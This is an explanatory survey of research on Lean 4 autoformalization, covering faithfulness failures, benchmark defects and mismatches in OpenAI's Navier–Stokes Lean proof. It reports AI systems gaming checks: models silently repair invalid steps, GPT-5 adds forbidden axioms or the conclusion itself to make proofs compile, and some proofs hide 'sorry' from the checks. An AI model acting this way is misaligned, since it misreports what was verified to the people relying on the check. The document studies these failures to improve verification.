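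Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, avoided this noise by using models that returned identical text for identical requests. They wrote 60 fixed rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and applied them to theorem statements from miniF2F and from ProofNet#, a set of 185 undergraduate theorems. They tested four OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5.4, o1 and o4-mini) and three small open-weight models.

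When both wordings produced Lean code that compiled, the two formal statements were mostly equivalent and often identical. Most of the divergence came from code that did not compile. On the undergraduate theorems, a third to a half of the failures involved a name that does not exist in Mathlib, such as `SimpleGroup` for `IsSimpleGroup`. On the competition problems, faulty syntax was a more common cause.

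Only 19% to 56% of the pairs were equivalent, depending on the model and dataset, but these figures are hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues say they count a pair as non-equivalent if either output fails to compile. Yet for the OpenAI models, both outputs compiled in at most 21% of the pairs, so the higher percentages are impossible under that definition.

Their compile rates are more informative, and imply that for each OpenAI model and dataset, 72% to 87% of the pairs failed to compile in both wordings. Rewording changed whether the code compiled in only about 3% to 11% of pairs. These models mostly couldn't write working Lean, whatever the wording. Newer models have largely overcome that problem, as GPT-6 Astra's compile rate in *Beyond Compilation* shows.

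### Changing one number, symbol or step

Gui and colleagues made 2,637 local perturbations, which are edits that change the mathematics. Each one changed a number, reversed a symbol (such as ≤ to ≥) or deleted the justification of a step while keeping its conclusion. A model judge then checked the corresponding place in the Lean code and labelled the output "faithful" if the edit was still there, "reverted" if the original content had returned, and "unclear" if it found neither.

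The table gives the results for changed numbers on miniF2F. The percentages are the share of faithful outputs among those labelled faithful or reverted.

| System | Number changed in the proof | Number changed in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 1.7B | 7.3% | 82.9% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 5.3% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8.3% | 66.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 10.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 22.8% |
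| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 52.8% |

All seven systems usually discarded changes to the proof. In one problem, the edited text said to rewrite 4 as 5², but ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2², as in the original. The two systems built for translating proofs did better than the rest but still reverted most of the edits the judge could trace.

Many outputs were unclear. Of Gemini's 241 outputs for changed numbers in proofs, 3 kept the new number, 70 restored the old one, and the other 168 showed neither. This often happens when a model proves the result with a single automated command, without writing the intermediate step. Such outputs do not test the written step, so excluding them from the percentages makes the systems look somewhat better than they were.

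The results for deleted justifications are less troubling, because filling a gap with a valid argument shows that the claim is true, whereas changing 16 back to 14 hides a false claim. The judge counted an output as reverted if it contained any proof of the unjustified claim, even a one-word command. On miniF2F, between 57% and 86% of the traceable outputs contained such a proof. A formal proof has to fill gaps that a written proof leaves open, so *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* considers perfect faithfulness unattainable. Gui and colleagues reply that they deleted only reasoning that the original spelled out.

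The instructions also encouraged repairs. They called for "correct Lean 4 formalizations" and a theorem that compiles, but a faithful version of a false step usually can't compile without a `sorry`. Gui and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such prompts are standard. Their experiment therefore shows what these models do by default, and different instructions might produce different results.

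### Detecting repairs with a prover

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) detect some repairs without asking a judge to compare meanings. They treat each step of an argument as a small theorem, with assumptions and a conclusion. A faithful formal version is true exactly when the conclusion follows from the assumptions. So if a prover proves the formal version of an invalid step, the translation must have changed something. They call this silent correction. The opposite failure, in which a valid step becomes a false formal statement, is error induction.

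In one example of error induction, Herald, a small model trained for autoformalization, turned a true statement into a false one. The source stated that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 for the three roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1. Herald kept the fact that abc = 1 but dropped the condition that a, b and c are the roots. The prover refuted the formalization with 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 and whose cubes add up to −1.

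The benchmark starts from 12,784 steps in solutions that human experts had marked as error-free. GPT-5.2 changed each step slightly to make it invalid, and three model judges rated 97.8% of the changes effective on average. Each system then translated both versions of each step, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove every formal statement and its negation.

Let *R* be the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refuted, *P* the share of invalid steps whose translation it proved, and *F* the share of all inputs for which the system produced no usable Lean. Then at least this share of all the translations was unfaithful, apart from a small error due to ineffective changes:

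(R + P)/2 + F

A better prover could only raise this bound. The bound can also miss many mistranslations, since a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1 would score perfectly.

Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained for autoformalization (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four general-purpose ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7). Goedel had the best overall score of the small models but silently corrected the most steps on the three hardest of the four datasets. It scored well because it usually produced usable Lean and rarely turned a valid step into a false statement. The overall score is therefore misleading for someone who wants to find mistakes, and *P* matters more.

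The general-purpose models silently corrected fewer steps than the small ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better overall scores than Goedel on every dataset. But Cornish and colleagues had told the general-purpose models not to correct mistakes and had shown them examples of false statements translated as written. When Gui and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for Lean that compiles, it restored nearly every traceable number. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the instructions, because one task required a proof and the other only a statement. Still, it suggests that anyone who wants mistakes preserved should ask for that explicitly.

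The examples show several ways to turn an invalid step into a provable statement:

| Invalid step | What the model wrote | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun wrote the correct product, 108 | The mistake is gone |
| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | Kimina made x a natural number | No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus made n a natural number | Lean rounds both fractions down to 0 |
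| A segment has length 12 (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 wrote 12 = 12 | The geometry is gone |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 added this equation as a hypothesis | The theorem assumes its conclusion |

Only StepFun corrected the mistake itself. The other models left the wrong number or formula in place and changed what surrounded it. A reader who checks only whether the 51 is still there would think Kimina's version is faithful, and the labels used by Gui and colleagues have the same weakness. The prover reveals the change by proving a claim that should be false.

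### Bending the premises to obtain a proof

A model that has to produce a proof might also choose convenient premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation that lets a proof compile when a faithful translation would not. The definition depends on the outcome and does not require intent by the model.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to decide, for 303 logic problems in English, whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given the premises. The models wrote the premises as new Lean axioms and had no reviewed library definitions to rely on, so a convenient mistranslation could easily make a proof possible.

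In the simplest setting, the model chose its own answer and wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In a second setting, Kim and colleagues ran each problem twice, asking once for a proof that the conclusion was true and once for a proof that it was false, and the model could also report failure. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation can support at most one of the two answers, so proofs of both suggest an unfaithful translation. A third setting added a hint that a literal translation "may not be sufficient" and removed the example of a model reporting failure.

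The models mostly did not force a proof. When they had to argue for a given answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Of the 203 problems from the FOLIO dataset, only 7 to 11 per model and setting succeeded in both directions. Kim and colleagues traced many of these to faults in the dataset, mainly contradictory premises, and only 0 to 4 remained after they removed the faulty problems.

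They also had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 124 wrong answers with compiled proofs, and it judged the formalization faithful in 95. It judged 35% unfaithful with the hint and 16% without it. This could mean the hint encouraged gaming, but the percentages are based on only 17 and 12 unfaithful cases.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models did not systematically game the task when they wrote everything in one pass. They looked mainly for wrong answers and contradictory results, so they could have missed a distorted premise that led to the right answer. They checked a sample of correct answers for such premises, but used the same model judge, which missed some distortions in other cases.

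Results changed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without modifying either. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite an explicit instruction not to. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, it added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 made its mistakes in the first stage and almost never changed anything in the second.

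In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about a place and the conclusion as a fact about an event. It had no rule connecting the two, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. The resulting proof compiled, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a fact about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial.

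A tool like Comparator can catch GPT-5's change by comparing the axioms before and after, but not DeepSeek-R1's, because the distorted premise is already in the reference file. The model judge missed that distortion too, so a person has to check the formal premises against the English.

### When a repair helps and when it misleads

Repairing a faulty argument during formalization is useful to someone who only needs the theorem to be true. But it hides the error from people who want to know whether the argument as written is right, such as a student or a developer checking a model's chain of reasoning.

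When a model silently repairs errors as it formalizes a proof, successful compilation can be almost no evidence that the written proof was correct. Suppose that one in ten written proofs contains a wrong step, that the model repairs nine in ten of those, and that only the unrepaired ones fail to compile. Then 99% of the proofs compile, and about 9% of those were wrong as written, compared with 10% of all the proofs.

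Better provers won't necessarily solve this. On Vals AI's *ProofBench*, a leaderboard for formal theorem proving, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 100%, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each score 99%. The four studies did not include these models. They should produce fewer compile errors, but a stronger prover can also repair more mistakes in the argument it is formalizing. In the polynomial example from Bastounis and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra Ultra replaced a false factorization without mentioning it.

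One remedy is to show users what the system formalized. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for undergraduates who don't know Lean. It translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, checks it, and displays an English version of the formal step beside the original, so the student can see whether the tool checked the intended claim. However, the translation back into English can hide a discrepancy between the original step and the Lean version.

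*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* describes a stricter method, used on the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Its system, Pistis, splits a written proof into individual claims and fixes a formal version of each before searching for proofs. A person or a model checks that the formal claims match the text. The prover may then add intermediate steps but not alter those claims. If the system fails to prove a claim, it tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample.

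Pistis marked 52 gaps in 92 propositions, including two wrong citations. In one, the translated text cites a proposition about halving an angle instead of the one about halving a line. Pistis also refuted an AI-written proof about isosceles triangles, which claimed that extending one of the equal sides past the base forms a right angle between the extension and the base. That angle is always obtuse, because the base angles are acute.

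The method has so far worked only in Euclidean geometry. It also requires much more checking than a statement audit, because someone has to compare every claim in the written proof with its formal version.

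## Errors found in the benchmarks that score Lean provers

A benchmark for Lean provers is a set of formal statements without proofs, and a prover's score is the share it proves. People or models translated these statements from textbooks and competitions, and their translations can be as unfaithful as any others. A mistranslation lowers every prover's score if it makes a statement false, and inflates scores if it makes the statement too easy.

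Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used benchmarks. Their programs checked 13 versions of these benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with machine-checkable evidence of a defect.

| Benchmark | Problems | Contents | Certified findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | Competition problems | 0 to 13, depending on the version |
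| ProofNet | 371 | Undergraduate textbook problems | 5 in the original, 1 in the corrected ProofNet# |
| FormalMath | 5,560 | Olympiad to undergraduate problems | 141 |
| CombiBench | 100 | Combinatorics problems | 1 |
| ProverBench | 325 | Mostly textbook and tutorial examples | 208 |

The totals are not counts of faulty problems, because some versions share problems and one problem can trigger several findings.

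Most of the uncertified findings are warnings about arithmetic. Lean defines a/0 as 0, and its subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. When a statement contains a division, the checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and warns if it cannot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand. In 42 cases the necessary condition was missing, and in the other 13 it was present in a form the checker did not recognize.

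### False statements, vacuous statements and axioms

One checker searches for counterexamples to a theorem by trying small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. It accounts for 79 of the findings.

A problem in FormalMath shows how Lean's subtraction can make a true statement false. It claims that the first of these sets is strictly contained in the second:

```
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
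  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4*b + 5}
```

In ordinary arithmetic, the first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and the second contains those numbers and also 1. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3, so all three values give 5, and the second set loses 1 and 2. The second set is therefore contained in the first instead of containing it. Replacing the natural numbers `ℕ` with the integers `ℤ` throughout fixes the statement.

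A second checker looks for vacuous theorems, like the earlier one about a prime equal to 4. Their hypotheses contradict each other, so any conclusion follows:

```
theorem anything (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : 0 < x) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  omega
```

The command `omega` does integer arithmetic. It finds that x cannot be both negative and positive, and that completes the proof.

The contradiction is usually harder to see. Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a(d) for the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a(n). The Lean version is:

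```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by sorry
```

The word "positive" is missing, so the hypothesis also has to hold for n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, whose sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, and no sequence satisfies it. The correction is to restrict n in two places:

```
theorem corrected (a : ℕ → ℕ)
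    (ha : ∀ n, 0 < n → ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, 0 < n → n ∣ a n := by sorry
```

The conclusion needs the condition too, because 0 divides only 0, and nothing in the problem makes a(0) equal to 0.

Zero caused a similar fault in CombiBench. In a problem about an infinite repeating word, N is the word's shortest period, so the Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 met the Lean definition of a period for every word, contradicting the requirement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model-written proof that derives this contradiction without using any of the combinatorics. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

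A third checker flags axioms in the problem files. All 199 of these findings are in ProverBench, and they seem to make up half of the 398 certified findings. One of the axioms states that −1 < −a/(1 + a) for every real a > −1. The inequality is true, but a prover should have to prove it, and the axiom lets the prover cite it instead.

### Errors that need a reader

These programs check only the Lean code, so they can't detect when a sound Lean statement omits part of the English problem. A 1983 Olympiad problem requires proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and finding when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. Another problem defines a function f and requires the value of f(4, 1981), but the miniF2F version requires proving a formula that relates f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y), which helps with the calculation but doesn't complete it.

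Sometimes the English problem statement is wrong as well. A ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left side should be u + x√3. The Lean version contains the same mistake and also omits the definition of u.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used models to check 92 problems, many with known errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.2 detected 91%, with 24% of its flags correct. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on research projects suggest that newer models are better judges, but even these older ones could help a human reviewer decide where to look first.

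A strong prover can find false statements by proving their negations. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that refuted 22 benchmark statements in this way, with Lean proofs of each refutation. Two were in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. One of these concerns a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. If f(2/3) = 3/2, the task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version ends with:

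```
f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f 1/2)
```

Lean parses `f 1/2` as f(1) divided by 2. Any finite sum of powers of 2/3 has a power of 3 as its denominator, so it can't equal 3/2, and infinitely many coefficients must be 1. The series for f(1) therefore diverges. Lean gives a divergent series the value 0, so `f 1/2` becomes 0/2, which is rational. Writing `f (1/2)` fixes the problem.

This method needs no English text, but it can't detect statements that are merely too weak.

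### Faulty scoring and the published proofs

A benchmark also needs code to determine which proofs count. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let `apply?`, a command that searches for a useful lemma, leave a hidden `sorry` in a proof. Combined with a particular type error, this made Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had not checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify three such proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

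Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found more of them by listing the axioms that every compiled proof depended on. On PutnamBench, with 128 attempts per problem, they discarded 8 proofs that the 7B version of the same model produced by ordinary sampling and 19 that it produced by tree search. All of these had compiled and passed a text search for the word `sorry`, but their axioms included `sorryAx`, which marks a missing proof.

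In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited the proofs that developers had released for three provers. Their tool lists the axioms each proof uses, looks for banned commands, tries to find a counterexample to the statement, and scores how well the statement matches the English problem.

The axiom check mostly supported the published results. None of the 635 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover contained a `sorry`, and all 438 of DeepSeek's used only the standard axioms. Eleven of Kimina's 197 used `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and so requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Excluding these eleven would lower Kimina's score on the 244 test problems from 80.7% to 76.2%. The "proofs" released for the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the benchmark's own statements, each still ending in `sorry`, so there were no proofs to audit.

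The alignment check rated 15.2% of the statements behind DeepSeek's miniF2F test results as misaligned with the English. The check uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are, which is a crude test of mathematical meaning. Yang and colleagues point out that their figure is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate found by human experts in *ReForm* (2025), but similar totals don't show that the model and the experts flagged the same statements. The experts were also strict, marking a Lean statement as incorrect if it contained the answer to a question that the English problem left open.

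### How far the scores move

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the English and Lean statements of more than half of miniF2F's problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements and retested five provers. On the easier of their two corrected versions, scores on the test problems fell by 5.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The provers' ranking did not change.

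The results for Goedel-Prover-V2, the best of them, show defects pulling in both directions:

| Test problems, by fault in the original | Number | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Simplified | 40 | 37 | 33 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 42 | 36 |
| All test problems | 244 | 200 | 181 |

If the three groups don't overlap, they account for a net loss of only 2 problems, and the remaining 146 problems account for the other 17. So restoring the oversimplified problems explains only part of the fall.

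Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on 20 problems that their tools had certified as defective. Two provers solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

False statements matter more as provers improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures. In the original miniF2F test, 13 of the 244 problems are unprovable, so even a perfect prover would score only 94.7%.

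### Repairs and old copies

Maintainers have fixed many of the reported errors. The first version of a CombiBench problem about 997 points in the plane allowed all the points to coincide, which made the claim false. A later version requires them to be distinct. The maintainers of arXivLean, a benchmark drawn from research papers, removed both statements that *Maestro* refuted. One of them was already wrong in the source paper.

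*Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a public collection of solved and open research problems in Lean. Its maintainers regularly run AI provers on it, partly to expose faulty statements, and have fixed 291 so far. *h1* (2026) describes one faulty entry, a variant of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that omitted the standard condition that any two distinct points of the space have disjoint neighbourhoods. Without that condition, the statement has a counterexample unrelated to the real conjecture, so a model could have appeared to settle a famous problem by exploiting the omission. The maintainers have since added the condition.

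Old versions of a benchmark stay in circulation after corrected ones appear. At least five groups have published their own miniF2F, and researchers often don't report which one they used. The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues found no certified defects in Harmonic's version, 13 in an early version by another maintainer, and 6 in that version's current successor.

Ospanov and colleagues supply a Lean proof of every problem in their corrected miniF2F, but the audit reports three certified counterexamples in each of the benchmark's two forms. A statement can't have both a valid proof and a counterexample, so either the files changed between the two checks or one of the checks was wrong.

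### AutoformBench

Meta responded to the weaknesses of older benchmarks by having people write and audit the statements from the start. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) presents 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly university lecture notes, on subjects from number theory to probability. Mathematicians with Lean experience, hired through an annotation company, wrote each target statement and the definitions it needs. A second expert then reviewed them, and Arnal and colleagues also reviewed them with help from AI models.

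The audit found at least one error in a source. A book on submodular functions omits two factors of 1/2 from its formula for the smallest value of such a function. For a one-element set whose only nonempty subset has the value −1, the printed formula gives −2 instead of −1. The Lean statement uses the corrected formula; a literal translation would have added another impossible problem to the benchmark.

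A model gets the Lean statement, the surrounding definitions and the written proof. It can search Mathlib, run Lean and spend up to $200 per task. Comparator then checks the result in a clean copy of the project, and Nanoda, an independent checker, checks the proof again.

| Model | Tasks solved, out of 341 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 |
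| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 |

All nine models solved 129 of the tasks, and none solved 59. GPT-6 Astra alone solved another 66.

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model can build the supporting theory that Mathlib lacks. In GPT-6 Astra's solutions, 94% of the code the proofs relied on was in extra definitions and lemmas, and only 6% was in the proofs of the target statements. The more code Astra needed for a task, the fewer models solved it (correlation −0.84). Models also did not specialize by field. In most pairs, the stronger model solved nearly every task the weaker one did.

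Claude Opus 5 solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics but only 7 of 27 on elliptic curves. Missing theory is a plausible reason, since Mathlib covers some fields much better than others. But difficult theorems also tend to have long proofs, so the correlation can't separate the effect of missing theory from the difficulty of the theorem itself.

The written proofs made little difference. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, at the same settings. Feedback from Lean mattered far more. On the 230 tasks with a single statement to prove, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could use the tools and revise its work, but only 6 in a single attempt without them.

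Experts have already translated the statements in AutoformBench, so despite its name, it doesn't test whether models can translate them. The reliability of its scores depends on the experts' audit, and no outside group has yet published a check of that audit. At least one model solved 282 of the tasks, so their statements are provable, though some could be weaker than the original theorems. The other 59 have no Lean proof yet, so some may be false as written, like the 13 in miniF2F.

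## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a flow can blow up when a smooth external force acts on it.

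OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof together. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model finished the written proof on September 5, after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. The Lean code proves the formal theorem, but in October Bastounis and colleagues found places where it differs from the written proof, so the Lean check does not certify the written argument.

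### What the theorem says

For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, under an external force f, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and div u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second is the condition that the fluid is incompressible. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) restates OpenAI's main theorem. The theorem is that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region, and a flow that starts at rest and stays smooth until time 1. The flow's kinetic energy stays finite, but its top speed becomes unbounded as time 1 approaches.

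OpenAI's construction gets its force f by putting a velocity field u into the left side of the first equation. This gives a force for any smooth, incompressible field, but keeping f smooth while u blows up is hard. Lei and Ren (2026) explain how the construction does this in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. It starts with a shrinking vortex that would need an unbounded force in a ring-shaped region around its axis. Rapidly oscillating pulses inside that region carry momentum, and their average effect cancels the unbounded part. Each correction leaves smaller errors, and an infinite series of corrections leaves a smooth force. The corrections stay inside the ring, so they don't affect the growing speeds outside it.

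According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean code, the first formal theorem is that for some smooth starting flow and force, no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy exists for all time. So besides constructing a flow that blows up, the proof must rule out a second flow, with the same start and force, that never blows up. Lemma 10.5 of the written paper does this. The second formal theorem is a similar result for flows that are periodic in space. The two theorems correspond to versions C and D of the official prize problem.

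### Auditing the formal statement

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the formal statement still needs a human audit. In a comment on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, one reader argued that a wrongly translated statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, then added, "Presumably that's been checked carefully by now." *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that, as of September 20, a search had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code in a clean environment, audited its axioms and confirmed that it states versions C and D.

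An auditor has less to read here than for the Hodge conjecture, because Mathlib already contains derivatives, integrals and smooth functions. OpenAI's repository includes instructions for running Comparator, and an outsider could take the challenge statement from another source, such as *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of all seven prize problems. Its maintainers store the official problem descriptions beside the Lean statements, along with small compiled tests. Some of these tests show why the maintainers rejected a formulation, and should stop compiling once someone repairs the flawed statement. Later auditors can use these tests as a record of mistakes that earlier readers caught.

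Some announced proofs are rejected before anyone audits their formal statements. In January 2026 Buzzard recalled in the *Zulip Chat Archive* that he had dismissed an earlier claim about Navier–Stokes on its first day because the Lean code offered as evidence did not compile.

### Four extra derivatives or five

The first mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues describe is in Lemma 8.6 of the written paper. The lemma concerns smooth functions F of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat with period 1 in each variable and have average zero. It uses this operator:

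N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂

For each such F there is exactly one function with average zero that N turns into F, written N⁻¹F. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives. Let ‖G‖ᵣ be the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. The two versions are then:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Written paper, equation (8.19) | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean code | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

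The constants C and K may depend on m but not on F. The Lean estimate is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F.

Both proofs write F as a Fourier series, a sum of waves with one for each pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂). Apart from a constant factor, N multiplies each wave's coefficient by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so N⁻¹ divides by that number. Since √2 is irrational, the number is zero only for k = (0, 0), whose coefficient is zero anyway. But it can be very close to zero for other k. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.029, and dividing by it makes the coefficient about 34 times larger. The paper uses the fact that the division never enlarges a coefficient by more than a constant times 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of k.

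The rest is a count of powers of |k|. Taking m derivatives of N⁻¹F multiplies a coefficient by up to |k|ᵐ, and the division can add one more power. On the other side, if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. That leaves 1/|k|³, so the paper needs this series to converge:

∑ 1/(1 + |k|)³

The sum converges because the number of pairs k at a distance of about r from the origin is proportional to r, so the sum behaves like ∑ r/r³ = ∑ 1/r². With only m + 3 derivatives, it would behave like ∑ 1/r, which diverges, so this argument requires at least four extra derivatives.

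The Lean proof takes the m + 1 powers first and then applies an auxiliary lemma, `coefficient_seminorm_bound`, which uses four more derivatives of its own. The total is (m + 1) + 4 = m + 5, and the series becomes:

∑ 1/(1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴

This series converges faster than necessary, like ∑ 1/r³, which requires the extra derivative. Other Lean theorems in the project, such as `inverse_finiteJets`, have the same m + 5.

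Because of this mismatch, nobody can cite the Lean code as a check of (8.19), or of any later step in the written proof that needs exactly four derivatives. The mismatch does not reveal an error in the paper, since the power count above proves the paper's estimate, and any analyst could check it in a few minutes. It also does not harm the Lean proof, because that proof assumes that F has derivatives of every order and evidently needs only the weaker bound.

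### A different route to uniqueness

Equation (10.19), the pressure-flux bound, is part of the proof that no second flow exists. The proof compares two solutions with the same starting flow and force, and aims to show that the difference between their velocities, w, is zero everywhere. The difference between their pressures is π. The proof works inside a large ball of radius R, using a function χ that equals 1 in the ball and fades to 0 outside it. It must bound the effect of the pressure where χ fades, which is the absolute value of the integral of π w·∇χ.

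Let A measure the size of the gradient of w in this region (an L² norm) and B the size of w itself (an L⁶ norm). The two bounds are:

| Source | Bound on the pressure term |
|---|---|
| Written paper, equation (10.19) | (C/R) [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)] |
| Lean code | C [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)] |

The last terms are equal once the paper's factor of 1/R is multiplied in, but the Lean bound also depends on A. The paper bounds B in terms of A, but this inequality can't remove A from the Lean bound, so Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean theorem does not give (10.19).

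The methods also differ. Both proofs express the pressure in terms of the velocities using Riesz transforms, operators that act on each frequency of a function separately. The paper bounds these transforms on L^(3/2), citing a known theorem. The Lean proof splits the integral into different factors and uses Sobolev's inequality, which bounds the L⁶ norm of a function by the L² norm of its gradient. This step introduces A, and it means that the Lean proof only has to bound the transforms on L², where the bound follows easily from their definition. GPT-6 Astra may have chosen this route because it was easier than formalizing the cited theorem.

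The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the paper's holds only at almost every time. Sobolev's inequality bounds B by a multiple of A + 1/R, so for large A the leading term of either bound is at most of order A^(3/2)/R. This similarity in size helps explain how both bounds can be used to prove the same lemma.

Bastounis and colleagues found the mismatches by asking GPT-6 Astra Ultra about each passage and telling it that they suspected a faulty translation. It answered in about three minutes each time. They describe the necessary manual checking of both texts as delicate and very time-consuming. Because the team was looking for differences, the two passages it found do not show how common such differences are in the whole project. Based on a preliminary look, the team also expects substantial mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, which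 describe fluids without viscosity.

### Why Lean accepts a different proof

Bastounis and colleagues trace the mismatches to the way people usually set up the task. The model receives a formal theorem and a written proof of it, drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Because acceptance by Lean is the only test, the quickest way to finish is often to replace a written step that is wrong or merely awkward to formalize. The experiments on silent repair created the same incentive.

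OpenAI's repository describes its contents as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the two papers. This is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could easily take it to include the lemmas and the reasoning, and the description is wrong about those in at least the two places described above.

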